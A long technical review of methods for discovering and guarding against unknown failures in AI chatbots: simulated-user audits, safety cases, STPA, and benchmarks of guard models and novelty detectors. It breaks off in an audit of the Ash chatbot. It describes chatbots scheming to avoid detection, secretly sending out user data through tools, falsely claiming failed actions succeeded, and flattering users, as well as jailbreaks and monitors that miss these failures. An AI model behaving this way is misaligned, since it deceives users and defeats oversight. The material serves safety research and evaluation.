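ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, also deals with harm that occurs although nothing has broken. For instance, a car may brake hard on a motorway because its camera mistakes a picture on a lorry for a pedestrian. The standard sorts driving scenarios according to whether the manufacturer knows about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely:

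| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Confirm by testing | Redesign the function or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| **Unknown** | No specific action possible | Search for these scenarios, and show that the risk from those not found is acceptably low |

A manufacturer cannot test unknown unsafe scenarios one by one, but it can search for them through analysis, including STPA, long drives in real traffic, and simulations that vary conditions at random. Each scenario it finds becomes a known unsafe scenario that engineers can deal with. The manufacturer also decides in advance what level of remaining risk is acceptable and how much testing would demonstrate it, without having to show that no unknown unsafe scenarios remain. It continues to watch for new scenarios after the vehicle goes on sale.

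By the rule of three, a manufacturer needs about 300,000 hours of representative driving without a harmful event to show with 95% confidence that such events happen less than once every 100,000 hours. A chatbot developer can sort scenarios and set targets the same way.

### A map made from simulated users

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) presents SIM-VAIL, a system that searches systematically for failures not yet observed. One language model plays a vulnerable user, a second is the chatbot under test, and a third judges the replies.

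The study used 30 user profiles, each combining one of five vulnerabilities with one of six intentions. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment. The simulated users wanted the chatbot to confirm a harmful belief, reassure them so that they could avoid something, become their main emotional support, play down their symptoms, help with or approve a risky action, or glorify their distress. One profile in the supplementary information is a person in an elevated mood who feels fantastic and asks whether sleep and medication are really necessary. The simulated users were instructed not to ask for methods of self-harm or violence, so the chatbots could not pass just by refusing forbidden requests.

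Each profile was used in three conversations with each of nine models, 810 conversations in all. A conversation ended after ten exchanges, or sooner if the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed. The judge scored every exchange and every whole conversation on 13 kinds of mental-health risk, producing 92,807 ratings.

Concerning behaviour was widespread, though newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Among the vulnerabilities, concern scores were highest for psychosis and mania and lowest for OCD. Simulated users with OCD seldom drew concerning replies unless they sought emotional dependence or help with a risky action. Listing vulnerabilities and intentions separately would not have revealed this pattern. Simulated users with no vulnerability drew much less concerning replies to the same six kinds of request.

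The risk also built up over several turns, most steeply for mania and psychosis. Replies that each seemed supportive gradually reinforced the user's problem. To test whether the replies contributed, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's replies were less concerning for at least the next five exchanges. A safeguard that checks each reply separately could miss the build-up, but if it caught the first seriously concerning reply, it might prevent some of the later ones.

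The design probably exaggerates the build-up, since the simulated users had instructions to steer towards a failure. In the *Peer Review File*, a reviewer of the first version also objected that when a conversation stopped early, the analysis carried its last score forward to the tenth exchange, which could hide a later recovery. The reviewer was satisfied with the revised paper. Ten exchanges are still few, since the same reviewer notes that some users have exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot.

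To check the automated judge, 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of single exchanges. Their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and with one another's at only 0.41. The judge therefore predicted a clinician's rating about as well as another clinician would. That supports using it to compare chatbots across many conversations, but the clinicians agreed too little to provide a firm standard for any single reply. They found the simulated users convincing, rating about 80% of exchanges as plausible or genuine.

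The senior author's university, Oxford, warns in its announcement that the results do not estimate how often concerning interactions happen in ordinary use, because SIM-VAIL deliberately puts chatbots under pressure. The paper calls its findings a "risk floor". That term is reasonable if it means that at least these failures can occur, but not if it means a minimum rate in real conversations. *SimAI* (2026), which tests chatbots with 42 simulated users at risk of psychosis, similarly cautions that its results describe responses to simulations, not real patients.

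Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the models through programming interfaces rather than the consumer apps, so their tests did not include the apps' own filters, instructions and memory. The map shows where a safeguard is needed, but a developer with a safety layer would have to rerun the simulations with it in place to see whether it works. The senior author is a Microsoft employee, and Microsoft's Copilot was not among the nine models.

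### A deliberately narrow evaluation

Belli, Bentley and colleagues, most of whom work for the mental-health company Spring Health, took the opposite approach. They argue in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) that safety in mental health is so hard to quantify that an evaluation should concentrate on well-defined concerns. Their evaluation covers only suicide risk. Ten simulated users each have five conversations with a chatbot. The first version leaves out young people to keep it simple.

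A judge model then checks whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them directly, took suitable action, responded with understanding and avoided harmful language. It rates each of these as best practice, a missed opportunity, active damage or "not relevant". If the ratings show that a chatbot notices risk but fails to ask about it, it is fairly clear what the developer should fix. SIM-VAIL's scores are harder to interpret because its scales define only the end points, 1 and 10.

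Judging was difficult even with a narrow scope. In an early check on 75 conversations, Belli and colleagues found that the judge agreed with individual clinicians 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the question. The judge was more lenient than the clinicians, who also disagreed with one another. The researchers have since revised the scoring guide and the judge. They also worry that the leading models already score close to the maximum, in which case the evaluation will soon stop distinguishing between them.

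A developer would learn more from the broad map when looking for a chatbot's weaknesses, and more from the narrow test when trying to show that the chatbot handles a suicidal adult properly.

### Recording doubts in a safety case

Developers will still have some doubts when deciding whether to release a system, whatever mix of maps and tests they use. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It divides this main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence.

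For the eating-disorder chatbot, one of the smaller claims might be that a person in crisis reaches a member of staff within five minutes. The evidence is a log of response times. A reviewer objects that the log contains only the crises that the safety layer flagged. The developer can try to remove this doubt, for example by having someone read a random sample of unflagged conversations. If the doubt remains, the developer should record it next to the claim in the safety case, along with the reason for going ahead anyway, the person responsible and the event that would reopen the decision.

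Developers cannot name the failure modes missing from their list, but they can record, in the same way, reasons the list may be incomplete, such as that the hazard analysis considered no users under 18 or that the same team wrote both the safeguard and its tests. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety cases, has a symbol for a claim that still lacks support.

Recording a doubt helps only if someone acts on it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had left many hazards "open" or "unclassified", and that the officials who accepted it had not known how many. Developers also write most safety cases to obtain approval, which encourages them to look for evidence that the system is safe. An independent reviewer who is rewarded for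 finding doubts would help.

### Methods borrowed from hardware

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf, then at the security company Trail of Bits, argues that AI developers have often borrowed the wrong methods from safety engineering. Khlaaf particularly criticises the use of failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and the consequences, and fault tree analysis, in which they work out which combinations of failures would cause an accident. Both methods suit parts that fail at random and at measurable rates, like a valve that wears out, but software fails because of flaws in its design, whenever conditions expose them. Developers of a trained model design how it learns but not what it learns, so they know even less about where its flaws are than they would in ordinary software.

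The criticism does not apply directly to STPA, which Leveson and Thomas developed for much the same reasons. Khlaaf recommends methods that examine whole systems, and says STPA and safety cases are also necessary. But two of her reservations apply to these methods too. Developers cannot reliably quantify the novel failures of AI systems, which makes it hard to decide what risk is tolerable, and many of the techniques that give engineers confidence in ordinary software do not work on trained models.

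STPA also has a weakness when applied to language models. In its last step, the analyst asks why a controller would act unsafely. For aircraft brakes, the answer may be a specific delay or a faulty sensor, which an engineer can fix, but for a language model it may be only that the model sometimes misjudges messages. STPA is therefore more useful for analysing the parts around the model, such as the staff rota or the order in which the app displays text, than for predicting which messages the model will misjudge. The developer still needs simulations and tests to predict those errors.

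Khlaaf's own proposal adapts a practice from self-driving cars. Manufacturers define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as motorways in clear weather. She would have AI developers define one too, specifying the field of use, the users, the ways into the system, the characteristics that anti-discrimination rules protect and the assets at risk. Analysts would then consider every category, including those that don't seem risky. Tessa's move from women at risk of eating disorders to people who already had them would have required a new assessment. The proposal is much harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot because each intended use would need a separate assessment.

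### Coverage of what?

Coverage is the share of a chosen list of possibilities that tests have reached, so 100% coverage means only that the testers finished their list. SIM-VAIL tested every model with all 30 of its profiles, but eating disorders are not among its five vulnerabilities, so its coverage of Tessa's users was zero.

Lists made from past incidents have different gaps. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) bases its simulations on documented cases and sorts 51,693 harmful responses into 15 patterns. It does include anorexia, but it can't include a kind of harm that has never led to a documented case. Since the two approaches miss different things, a developer has good reason to use both.

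Even if an incomplete map is better than none, its users need to judge how incomplete it is. One way is to check whether the method would have predicted incidents that the analysts did not know about. Leveson and Thomas report that, in some comparisons, analysts had not been told about an accident and only those using STPA found its cause. They give no details beyond a general reference to workshop presentations, and they are the method's leading advocates, so the claim needs independent confirmation. In a study of a backup cooling system at Finland's Loviisa nuclear power station, STPA found every hazard scenario that engineers had previously identified with several other methods. This offers some support, although it compares STPA with other analyses rather than with accidents.

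Chatbot developers could run a similar check using public incident records. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collects 1,331 reported incidents in which AI plausibly harmed children or could have, and assigns each a main cause in the system's design, evaluation, release or use. A team could finalize its map, then ask people who did not help make it to match each incident in a random sample to a scenario on the map. If all the incidents in a sample of 60 matched, the rule of three would put the share of similar incidents missing from the map at no more than about 5%.

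A team's map of possible failures can easily pass a check against real incidents without having predicted them. A scenario called "the chatbot gives a harmful reply" matches almost everything, so a match should count only if the scenario would have led to a test that exposed the failure. The analysts may also remember the incidents, and a language model that helped them may have read about them in training. It is therefore safest to use incidents that happened after the team finished its map and the model's training ended. Even then, the check covers only harms that somebody noticed and reported.

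Anyone who already knows how Tessa failed can't use it as a fair test of STPA, but some of its failures look like the kind STPA is good at finding. An analyst who asked when praise would be the wrong response might well have thought of a user who plans not to eat. A diagram of the control structure would have had an arrow showing that the supplier could change the chatbot, but none showing that the charity would be told of the change.

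## Testing on known failures held back from training

To test how a safeguard might handle a failure that nobody has discovered, a developer can use a known failure mode as a stand-in. The developer removes every example of it from the safeguard's training data, trains the safeguard, and then checks whether it catches the failure.

For Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot, a developer could train a guard model on examples of dieting advice, calorie targets and weigh-ins, but leave out every exchange in which the chatbot praises a harmful plan. If the guard model still flags Tessa's praise for a user who planned not to eat, it has probably learned to recognize more than the kinds of failure in its training examples.

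### Holding back by source, by kind and by date

The simplest approach is to set aside a random share of the examples, but the safeguard will then have trained on others from the same sources. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates the results. Fomin combined 18 collections of prompts, about 105,000 prompts in total, and trained simple classifiers to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones using a language model's internal activity. The classifiers scored a malicious prompt higher than a harmless one 99.6% of the time with a random split, but only 91.2% of the time when Fomin held back whole collections.

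The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the collections that prompts came from. Eleven collections contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a prompt's source was often enough to classify it. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time.

Holding back by kind means removing one kind of failure from every source. The result depends on how much that kind differs from those that remain. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for attempts to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt. When each of four families of attack was held back in turn, the detector caught 99.98% of the held-back attacks on average, with no false alarms. But all four families have the same goal, so training on three may have given the detector most of what it needed to catch the fourth.

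Holding back failures by date means training on data up to a certain day and testing on those that appeared later. This is closer to a developer's real situation, and nobody has to decide what counts as a separate kind of failure. The drawback is that many later failures are variations on earlier ones.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, although they reconstructed part of the timeline from the jailbreaks' popularity on a website. The miss rate of a detector trained on the first month rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining it every week on its own labels, instead of new human ones, kept the overall miss rate to 0.3%. Piet and colleagues warn that this works only when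 attacks change gradually. A detector that misses a completely new attack will also mislabel it for the next round of training.

### BELLS and BELLS-O

In *BELLS*, Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024) proposed making such tests a standard part of comparing safeguards. Their plan included "established failure tests" for well-known problems, "emerging failure tests" for recent ones, and tests for more complex systems such as AI agents. The emerging failures would stand in for problems unknown to a safeguard's developers. They suggested keeping some of these tests private and having independent organisations run them, so that developers could not train on them.

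The 2024 paper included only one test, for agents, made up of 200 records of a language model playing text adventure games, half of them under instructions to behave unethically. It left the emerging failure tests for later. *BELLS*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, describes a version that holds back failures by date, testing each safeguard on types of jailbreak published after the safeguard's release.

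The project's successor, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), instead compares 33 safeguards from 17 developers on how many harmful cases they catch, how many false alarms they raise, how fast they are and what they cost. The test covers 11 categories of harm, 13 jailbreak techniques and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. It leaves out agents, real traffic and attacks spread over several messages. It also doesn't hold back any kinds of failure from training, which would be hard to do with finished products because outsiders cannot control their training data.

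Some of its results are still relevant to new failures. A strict setting of Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of harmful requests, the highest share of any safeguard tested. About 300 of the 1,100 harmful prompts were hand-written for the benchmark, so new wording alone evidently did not make it fail. A Qwen3Guard model of the same size did badly on the new prompts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, but those prompts were subtler, whereas Waibl and colleagues used only clear-cut cases. A safeguard may therefore handle new wording and still fail when the harm is less obvious.

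Waibl and colleagues also found that new test prompts can still be familiar to a safeguard. In their first run, a small model from the French company Mistral came out far ahead, catching about 97% of harmful content. Another Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. After a model from outside the comparison paraphrased them, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other safeguard's score changed much. The researchers think the small model had been picking up on traces of the other model's style.

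Publishing a failure does not ensure that safeguards will catch it either. In 2024 Dorn and colleagues cited jailbreaks that use pictures made of text characters as an example of an emerging failure. Two years later, the median safeguard in BELLS-O caught 11.6% of these jailbreaks.

### Seven kinds of failure held back

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test in which whole kinds of failure were held back from training. Developers train existing guard models on so much safety data that it is hard to find a failure that is new to them, and any that researchers did find would soon be in the next model's training data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, then tested them on seven kinds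 of failure excluded from that set. They call the benchmark MOOD, short for "Misalignment Out Of Distribution".

A guard model's recall depends on the score at which it flags a conversation. Feng and colleagues set this threshold so that only 1% of safe conversations like those in training exceeded it, or about 22 of the 2,160 in the test. They then counted how many harmful conversations of each kind exceeded the threshold. The results below are for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

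| Kind of failure | What the assistant does | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | Gives harmful replies like those in training | 90.8% |
| Controlling advice | Subtly steers the user towards self-damaging actions | 82.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user and endorses whatever they believe | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request that the user has disguised | 46.3% |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its written reasoning and tries to avoid detection | 37.1% |
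| Hidden tool use | Secretly uses a tool, for instance to send out the user's data | 2.8% |
| False claims about tools | Says that a failed or impossible action succeeded | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | Writes code that an attacker could exploit | 0.0% |

The paper gives the guard model's average recall as 38.8%, but this average includes the familiar failures as an eighth kind. The average for the seven held-back kinds alone is 31.3%.

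The guard model caught less than 1% of the failures involving insecure code and false claims about tools, which is worse than flagging 1% of conversations at random. In one test conversation, a tool for creating music playlists returns an error, but the assistant tells the user that the playlist is ready. Feng and colleagues think that the guard model had learned to treat all tool use as safe, because the tool calls in its training data always succeeded and were labeled "safe".

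To check that the held-back failures were absent from training, Feng and colleagues had a language model search samples of the training data for them. It usually found them in less than 1% of conversations, but it flagged 7.8% of those used to train the guard model as containing controlling advice. The researchers attributed most such matches to mistakes by the searching model. However, the guard model caught controlling advice more often than any other held-back failure, and this may be because controlling advice was less new to it than the others.

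These figures show what can happen when a failure falls outside the training data, even if the safeguard handles familiar failures well. They do not predict how well a commercial guard model would do, because commercial models train on many more kinds of failure.

### Novelty detectors

A guard model estimates how harmful a conversation is, while a novelty detector, or out-of-distribution detector, estimates how much the conversation differs from the detector's training data. A novelty detector needs no examples of harm, so it could in principle flag a failure that nobody has imagined. Feng and colleagues tried several kinds and got the best results from perplexity and Mahalanobis distance.

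Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability for each token based on the ones before it. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p* over all tokens)

Feng and colleagues trained a model to predict the safe conversations in their training set, so a high perplexity meant that a conversation was unlike the safe ones. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Perplexity worked well for detecting sycophancy, because flattery puts unexpected words throughout the reply. It worked badly for detecting false claims about tools, because only a few words in the conversation are unexpected and they have little effect on the average.

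Mahalanobis distance uses the guard model's internal activity instead. As the model reads a conversation, its final layer produces a long list of numbers, *h*. From the safe training conversations, the researchers calculate the average list, μ, and a matrix, Σ, that records how much the numbers usually vary and how they vary together. The distance of a new conversation is then

√((*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ))

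This divides each difference by the amount the number typically varies. A difference of 5 counts as 0.5 for a number that typically varies by 10, and as 5 for a number that typically varies by 1.

To combine a novelty detector with the guard model, Feng and colleagues add the two scores:

combined score = guard score + λ × novelty score

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the alarm threshold is 5 (these and the scores below are invented numbers). An ordinary safe conversation with a guard score of −4 and a distance of 60 has a total of −4 + 0.1 × 60 = 2, so there is no alarm. In another conversation, the assistant lies about a tool. The guard score of −3 looks safe, but the distance is 95, so the total is −3 + 0.1 × 95 = 6.5 and the system raises an alarm. The researchers set λ as high as they could without lowering recall on familiar failures, and did not use the held-back failures to choose it.

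Adding both detectors raised the average recall in the paper from 38.8% to 45.7%. For the seven held-back kinds of failure, it rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Almost all of the gain came on kinds that the guard model already partly caught, such as jailbreaks, where recall rose from 46.3% to 70.0%. Recall for the two kinds of tool deception and for insecure code stayed below 3%. The project's *MOOD Bench Leaderboard* lists Mahalanobis distance alone at 46.7% and the pair at 46.5%, so it isn't clear that the second detector adds anything on average.

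Part of the gain from Mahalanobis distance may also come from selection. Feng and colleagues compared six ways of reading the internal activity and used the best one for their main results. It averaged 44.8% recall, while the other five averaged 39.3% to 40.6%, hardly better than the guard model alone. The comparison they report uses the held-back failures themselves, so a developer facing an undiscovered failure could not choose the method this way.

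Feng and colleagues also argue that adding novelty detection can help more than using a much bigger guard model. This was true for Alibaba's Qwen models. On the seven held-back kinds, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors averaged 29.9%, compared with 28.5% for a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. It was not true for the Gemma models, where the smallest model with both detectors averaged 27.4% and the largest without them averaged 32.9%.

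### Unusual but harmless conversations

Novelty detectors also flag unusual but harmless conversations. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, which was almost absent from the training data. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity made the system flag 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance instead made it flag 98.4%. The 1% false positive rate applied only to conversations like those in training.

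The researchers then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data from which they calculated the distance. The false positive rate fell to 7.6%, and the average recall stayed at 44.8%. Developers can therefore remove a known source of false alarms with only a few examples, although 7.6% is still high for a busy service. The experiment did not include harmful Swahili conversations, and the corrected detector may be less likely to flag them because the language no longer makes them unusual.

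How the system handles a flagged conversation matters as much as the rate. Messages from people writing in a second language or in great distress may well look unusual. Passing their conversations to staff could help them, but an automatic refusal could turn away the people who most need the service.

Guerin, Delmas and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that novelty detection is the wrong basis for a safety monitor. The monitor's job is to catch a model's unsafe outputs, and a model can handle an unfamiliar input well or make a mistake on a familiar one.

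In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that many detectors cannot even recognise novelty reliably. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance barely beat chance at separating the dogs from the familiar images, scoring 0.537 where guessing scores 0.5. The classifier had learned to tell cats from trucks and aeroplanes, which did not require learning the features that distinguish cats from dogs. A guard model could have the same weakness, because it learns only what separates the safe and unsafe conversations in its training data. Feng and colleagues suspect that this is why the model's internal representations of several held-back failures were similar to those of its training data.

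Li and colleagues improved detection by more than 10 points on average by using only the most informative parts of the internal activity. But the parts that were best for one kind of novelty made the detector worse at recognising others, and nobody can choose the right parts for a failure still unknown. An earlier paper, *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023), similarly found that detectors were reliable only for the kinds of unexpected input their designers had in mind. It proposed combining several detectors, which gave more consistent results.

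### Whether more varied training data would be enough

Feng and colleagues tested whether a guard model trained on enough kinds of failure might learn to recognise harm in general, which would make novelty detectors unnecessary. They added some of the held-back kinds to the training data and measured recall on the others. However, recall could improve just because two kinds resemble each other. For example, training a guard model on one of the two forms of tool deception makes it better at catching the other.

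To separate the two effects, the researchers compared two arrangements for each kind of failure. In one, they trained six guard models, each on the original data plus one of the other six kinds, and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. In the other, they trained a single guard model on the original data plus all six kinds together. Both arrangements benefit from resemblances between kinds, but only the single model can learn something more general from the variety. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

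| Held-back kind | Original guard model | With both novelty detectors | Any of six models, one extra kind each | One model, six extra kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 89.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
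| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Average | 31.3% | 39.2% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

The single model was much better at catching scheming and hidden tool use, but on most other kinds the two arrangements performed similarly or the six models did better. Variety improved detection of scheming in all six model sizes tested. With the largest Qwen model, though, it worsened detection of false claims about tools, of which the single model caught 7.3% and the six models caught 27.8%. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

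The comparison may understate the benefit of more varied data. Six guard models that each wrongly flag 1% of safe conversations can together flag up to 6%, whereas the single model flags only 1%. At the same false positive rate, the six would have caught fewer failures. More varied data also raised average recall by more than the novelty detectors did. It did better on scheming, tool deception and, slightly, insecure code, though neither method was of any real use against insecure code. The detectors did better on the other three kinds of failure, so a developer has reason to use both.

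### A guard model that learns from what it flags

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses novelty detection to decide when to update a guard model. It measures each prompt's Mahalanobis distance from the guard model's training data and updates the model when that distance is large enough. In a test on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts, the detector flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 96.1%.

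AdaptiveGuard then needed a median of two updates, each on a single prompt, to reach its best performance against a new type of jailbreak. The hardest type took 38 updates. LlamaGuard, a widely used guard model from Meta, needed a median of four. Training a model on new attacks can worsen its performance on familiar prompts, but AdaptiveGuard kept an F1 score of 85% on those prompts, compared with 80% for the better of two LlamaGuard models.

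The recall of 95.5% is far higher than any in MOOD, but the test was easier. Yang and colleagues tested their system on ten new types of jailbreak after training it with 17,176 other jailbreaks as examples of unusual prompts. Feng and colleagues gave their detectors no such examples.

The test also contained no harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so a detector could do well by recognising the style. Waibl and colleagues included such requests, and the median specialised detector wrongly flagged 50.4% of them.

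In real use, jailbreaks would also make up far less than half of all prompts. The published figures imply that AdaptiveGuard's detector flagged about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, about 97% of the detector's alarms would be false. A system that learned from every flagged prompt as if it were an attack would be learning mostly from harmless prompts, so a person would have to check the flagged prompts first.

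### From held-back failures to undiscovered ones

These tests use only failures that people have already discovered, which may be easier to catch than undiscovered ones. Littlewood and colleagues observed that the most frequent faults in ordinary software show up first. People also tend to notice failures that look wrong, and a guard model may find the same ones easiest to catch. In the check on MOOD's data, a language model recognised 93% to 100% of the test conversations, but it had a short written description of each kind of failure, and nobody can write one for a failure that hasn't been discovered.

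Feng and colleagues also built their guard models on language models trained on text that probably discussed the held-back failures, such as sycophancy, jailbreaks and insecure code. They argue that this matters little, because models learn which behaviour is harmful mainly in later training, and the poor results support this argument. But a guard model would not have even this advantage against a failure that nobody has written about.

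On the other hand, some failures go undiscovered only because nobody has looked for them. Congratulating someone who plans not to eat is an obvious mistake to anyone who reads the transcript, and OpenAI's testers sensed something was wrong with the sycophantic update before any test measured it. A safeguard might catch failures like these more easily than a well-known but elaborate jailbreak. The results for held-back failures are probably too optimistic as a guide to undiscovered ones, but this is a judgement that the tests can't establish.

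Another problem is that the test covers few kinds of failure. MOOD's seven test sets contain 10,235 conversations, enough to measure recall on each kind, but the sample size for a claim about untested kinds is seven. Even if those seven were a random sample of all kinds of failure, the 95% interval for average recall would run from about 2% to 60%. A safeguard that caught all seven could still miss up to 35% of other kinds, by the same formula used for the upper limit after a run of passed tests. For the four families of attack on system prompts, the limit is 53%, despite the 99.98% recall.

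The method is most informative when a safeguard fails. Missing even one held-back kind of failure refutes the claim that a guard model has learned to recognise harm in general, and MOOD found three such kinds. A developer who sees this result before release knows not to rely on the guard model alone for unlisted failures. The test can also help developers choose between designs. A design that consistently catches more held-back failures than another is probably the better choice against undiscovered ones, even if nobody can say how many of those it would catch.

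A developer will normally put the held-back failures back into the training data before release, since leaving them out would make the product worse. The test therefore evaluates the method used to build the safeguard, rather than the released version, which has been trained on those failures. To test the released version, the developer can run it on each new failure that comes to light and record the miss rate before adding that failure to the training data. Each failure can be used this way only once, but after several years the developer would have a record of how the safeguard did on failures that were not yet known when it was built.

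## Finding new failures once people are using the system

Someone has to find a new failure before a developer can test a safeguard against it. Once a system is in use, a person or program usually finds the failure by checking real conversations, then reports it to the people who can fix it. They can then write a test for it, which makes it a listed failure mode, but users keep encountering it until then.

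### How often a failure happens before anyone notices

Suppose the developer has the same chance, *d*, of noticing each occurrence of a failure. On average, the developer will first notice the failure at occurrence number 1/*d*, which is the hundredth if *d* is 1%. By the arithmetic behind the rule of three, there is a 5% chance that the developer will miss all of the first 300 or so occurrences.

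The developer learns of a failure only if someone sees it, recognises it as a failure and tells the right people. If these steps have chances of 10%, 50% and 20%, *d* is 1%. Doubling any one of these chances halves the average number of occurrences before discovery. With Tessa, the last step seems to have failed at least once, since NEDA's chief executive did not know of an incident that her charity had reportedly raised with the supplier.

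Ordinary software monitoring does little to help find new failures, because it tracks only error rates, response times and whether the service is running. It would miss a chatbot congratulating a user for not eating, since the reply can arrive on time and without an error. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies 53% of verifiable public AI incidents as silent failures of this kind. It recommends also tracking the length of replies, their similarity to earlier ones and some measure of their quality.

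### Release in stages

A developer can release a system to a small group first and add users gradually. This does not change the average of 1/*d* occurrences before discovery, which is the same for a large service as for a small one. A large service just gets there sooner. Staged release reduces the harm done between discovery and repair:

total occurrences ≈ 1/*d* + (occurrences per day × days needed to withdraw or repair the system)

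Suppose a failure happens once in 10,000 conversations, the full service handles a million conversations a day, and withdrawing a version takes three days.

| Release | *d* | Failures per day | Average days until noticed | Average total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 1% | 100 | 1 | 400 |
| 1% of users | 1% | 1 | 100 | 103 |
| 1% of users | 25% | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The middle row assumes that the developer keeps the group small until it notices the failure. If the stage lasts only two weeks, the chance of noticing is about 13%, and the failure will probably reach everyone. With a *d* of 25%, the chance of noticing in those two weeks is about 97%. A small group is therefore most useful when the developer also monitors it more closely, which is feasible because there are fewer conversations to check.

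A small user trial of OpenAI's GPT-4o update did not reveal that the update was sycophantic. OpenAI then released it to all users over just two days, when it counted 500 million weekly users. Once the problem was clear, the company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, which removed much of the harm, and then took about 24 hours to restore the old version. It has since proposed an extra trial phase for users who volunteer to give feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concludes that OpenAI released the update prematurely.

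OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to its model for very long tasks when limited internal use revealed new failures. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and gave users more control.

### What monitors notice

The value of *d* can differ greatly from one failure to another, even with the same monitor. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke et al., 2026) tested a language model that checks whole conversations between users and AI therapists for eight kinds of risk. Clinicians wrote the 100 test conversations. The monitor caught every user who hinted at self-harm, but only 74% of the AI therapist's bad responses to such hints and 68% of its rude or otherwise inappropriate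 remarks.

Even 68% is high enough for a monitor that reads everything to detect a failure after one or two occurrences. But these rates are for listed failures in invented conversations, and *d* could be close to zero for a harm outside the eight categories. Halfway through the study, a human rater noticed that the instructions did not cover possible harm to children, and the researchers added it.

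A monitor could instead look for signs that something has gone wrong, without knowing what. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which a reasoning model examines how users respond to find unknown misbehaviour by the AI. Users' objections and corrections can alert such a monitor, but it may get no such signal from a user who enjoys the flattery or feels encouraged not to eat.

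Which failures reviewers find also depends on which conversations they read. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers in India that answers urgent or unsuitable questions with replies written by experts. Of 781 real questions, 17 triggered these replies. Three experts reviewed all 17 and found two errors, both needless refusals. Such a review can reveal false alarms, but someone has to read the other conversations to find missed emergencies. Clinicians also reviewed 59 of the chatbot's ordinary answers.

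### An audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, checked a much larger sample for missed alarms. They studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Ash has two systems for detecting suicide risk and self-harm. The conversational model can recognise the risk and give the user a crisis line number. A separate classifier reads only the user's messages. Its first stage flags anything that might be relevant, and a slower language model then checks each flag. If that model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources.

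The researchers sampled conversations from users who had agreed to this use of their data. An AI judge checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two clinical psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
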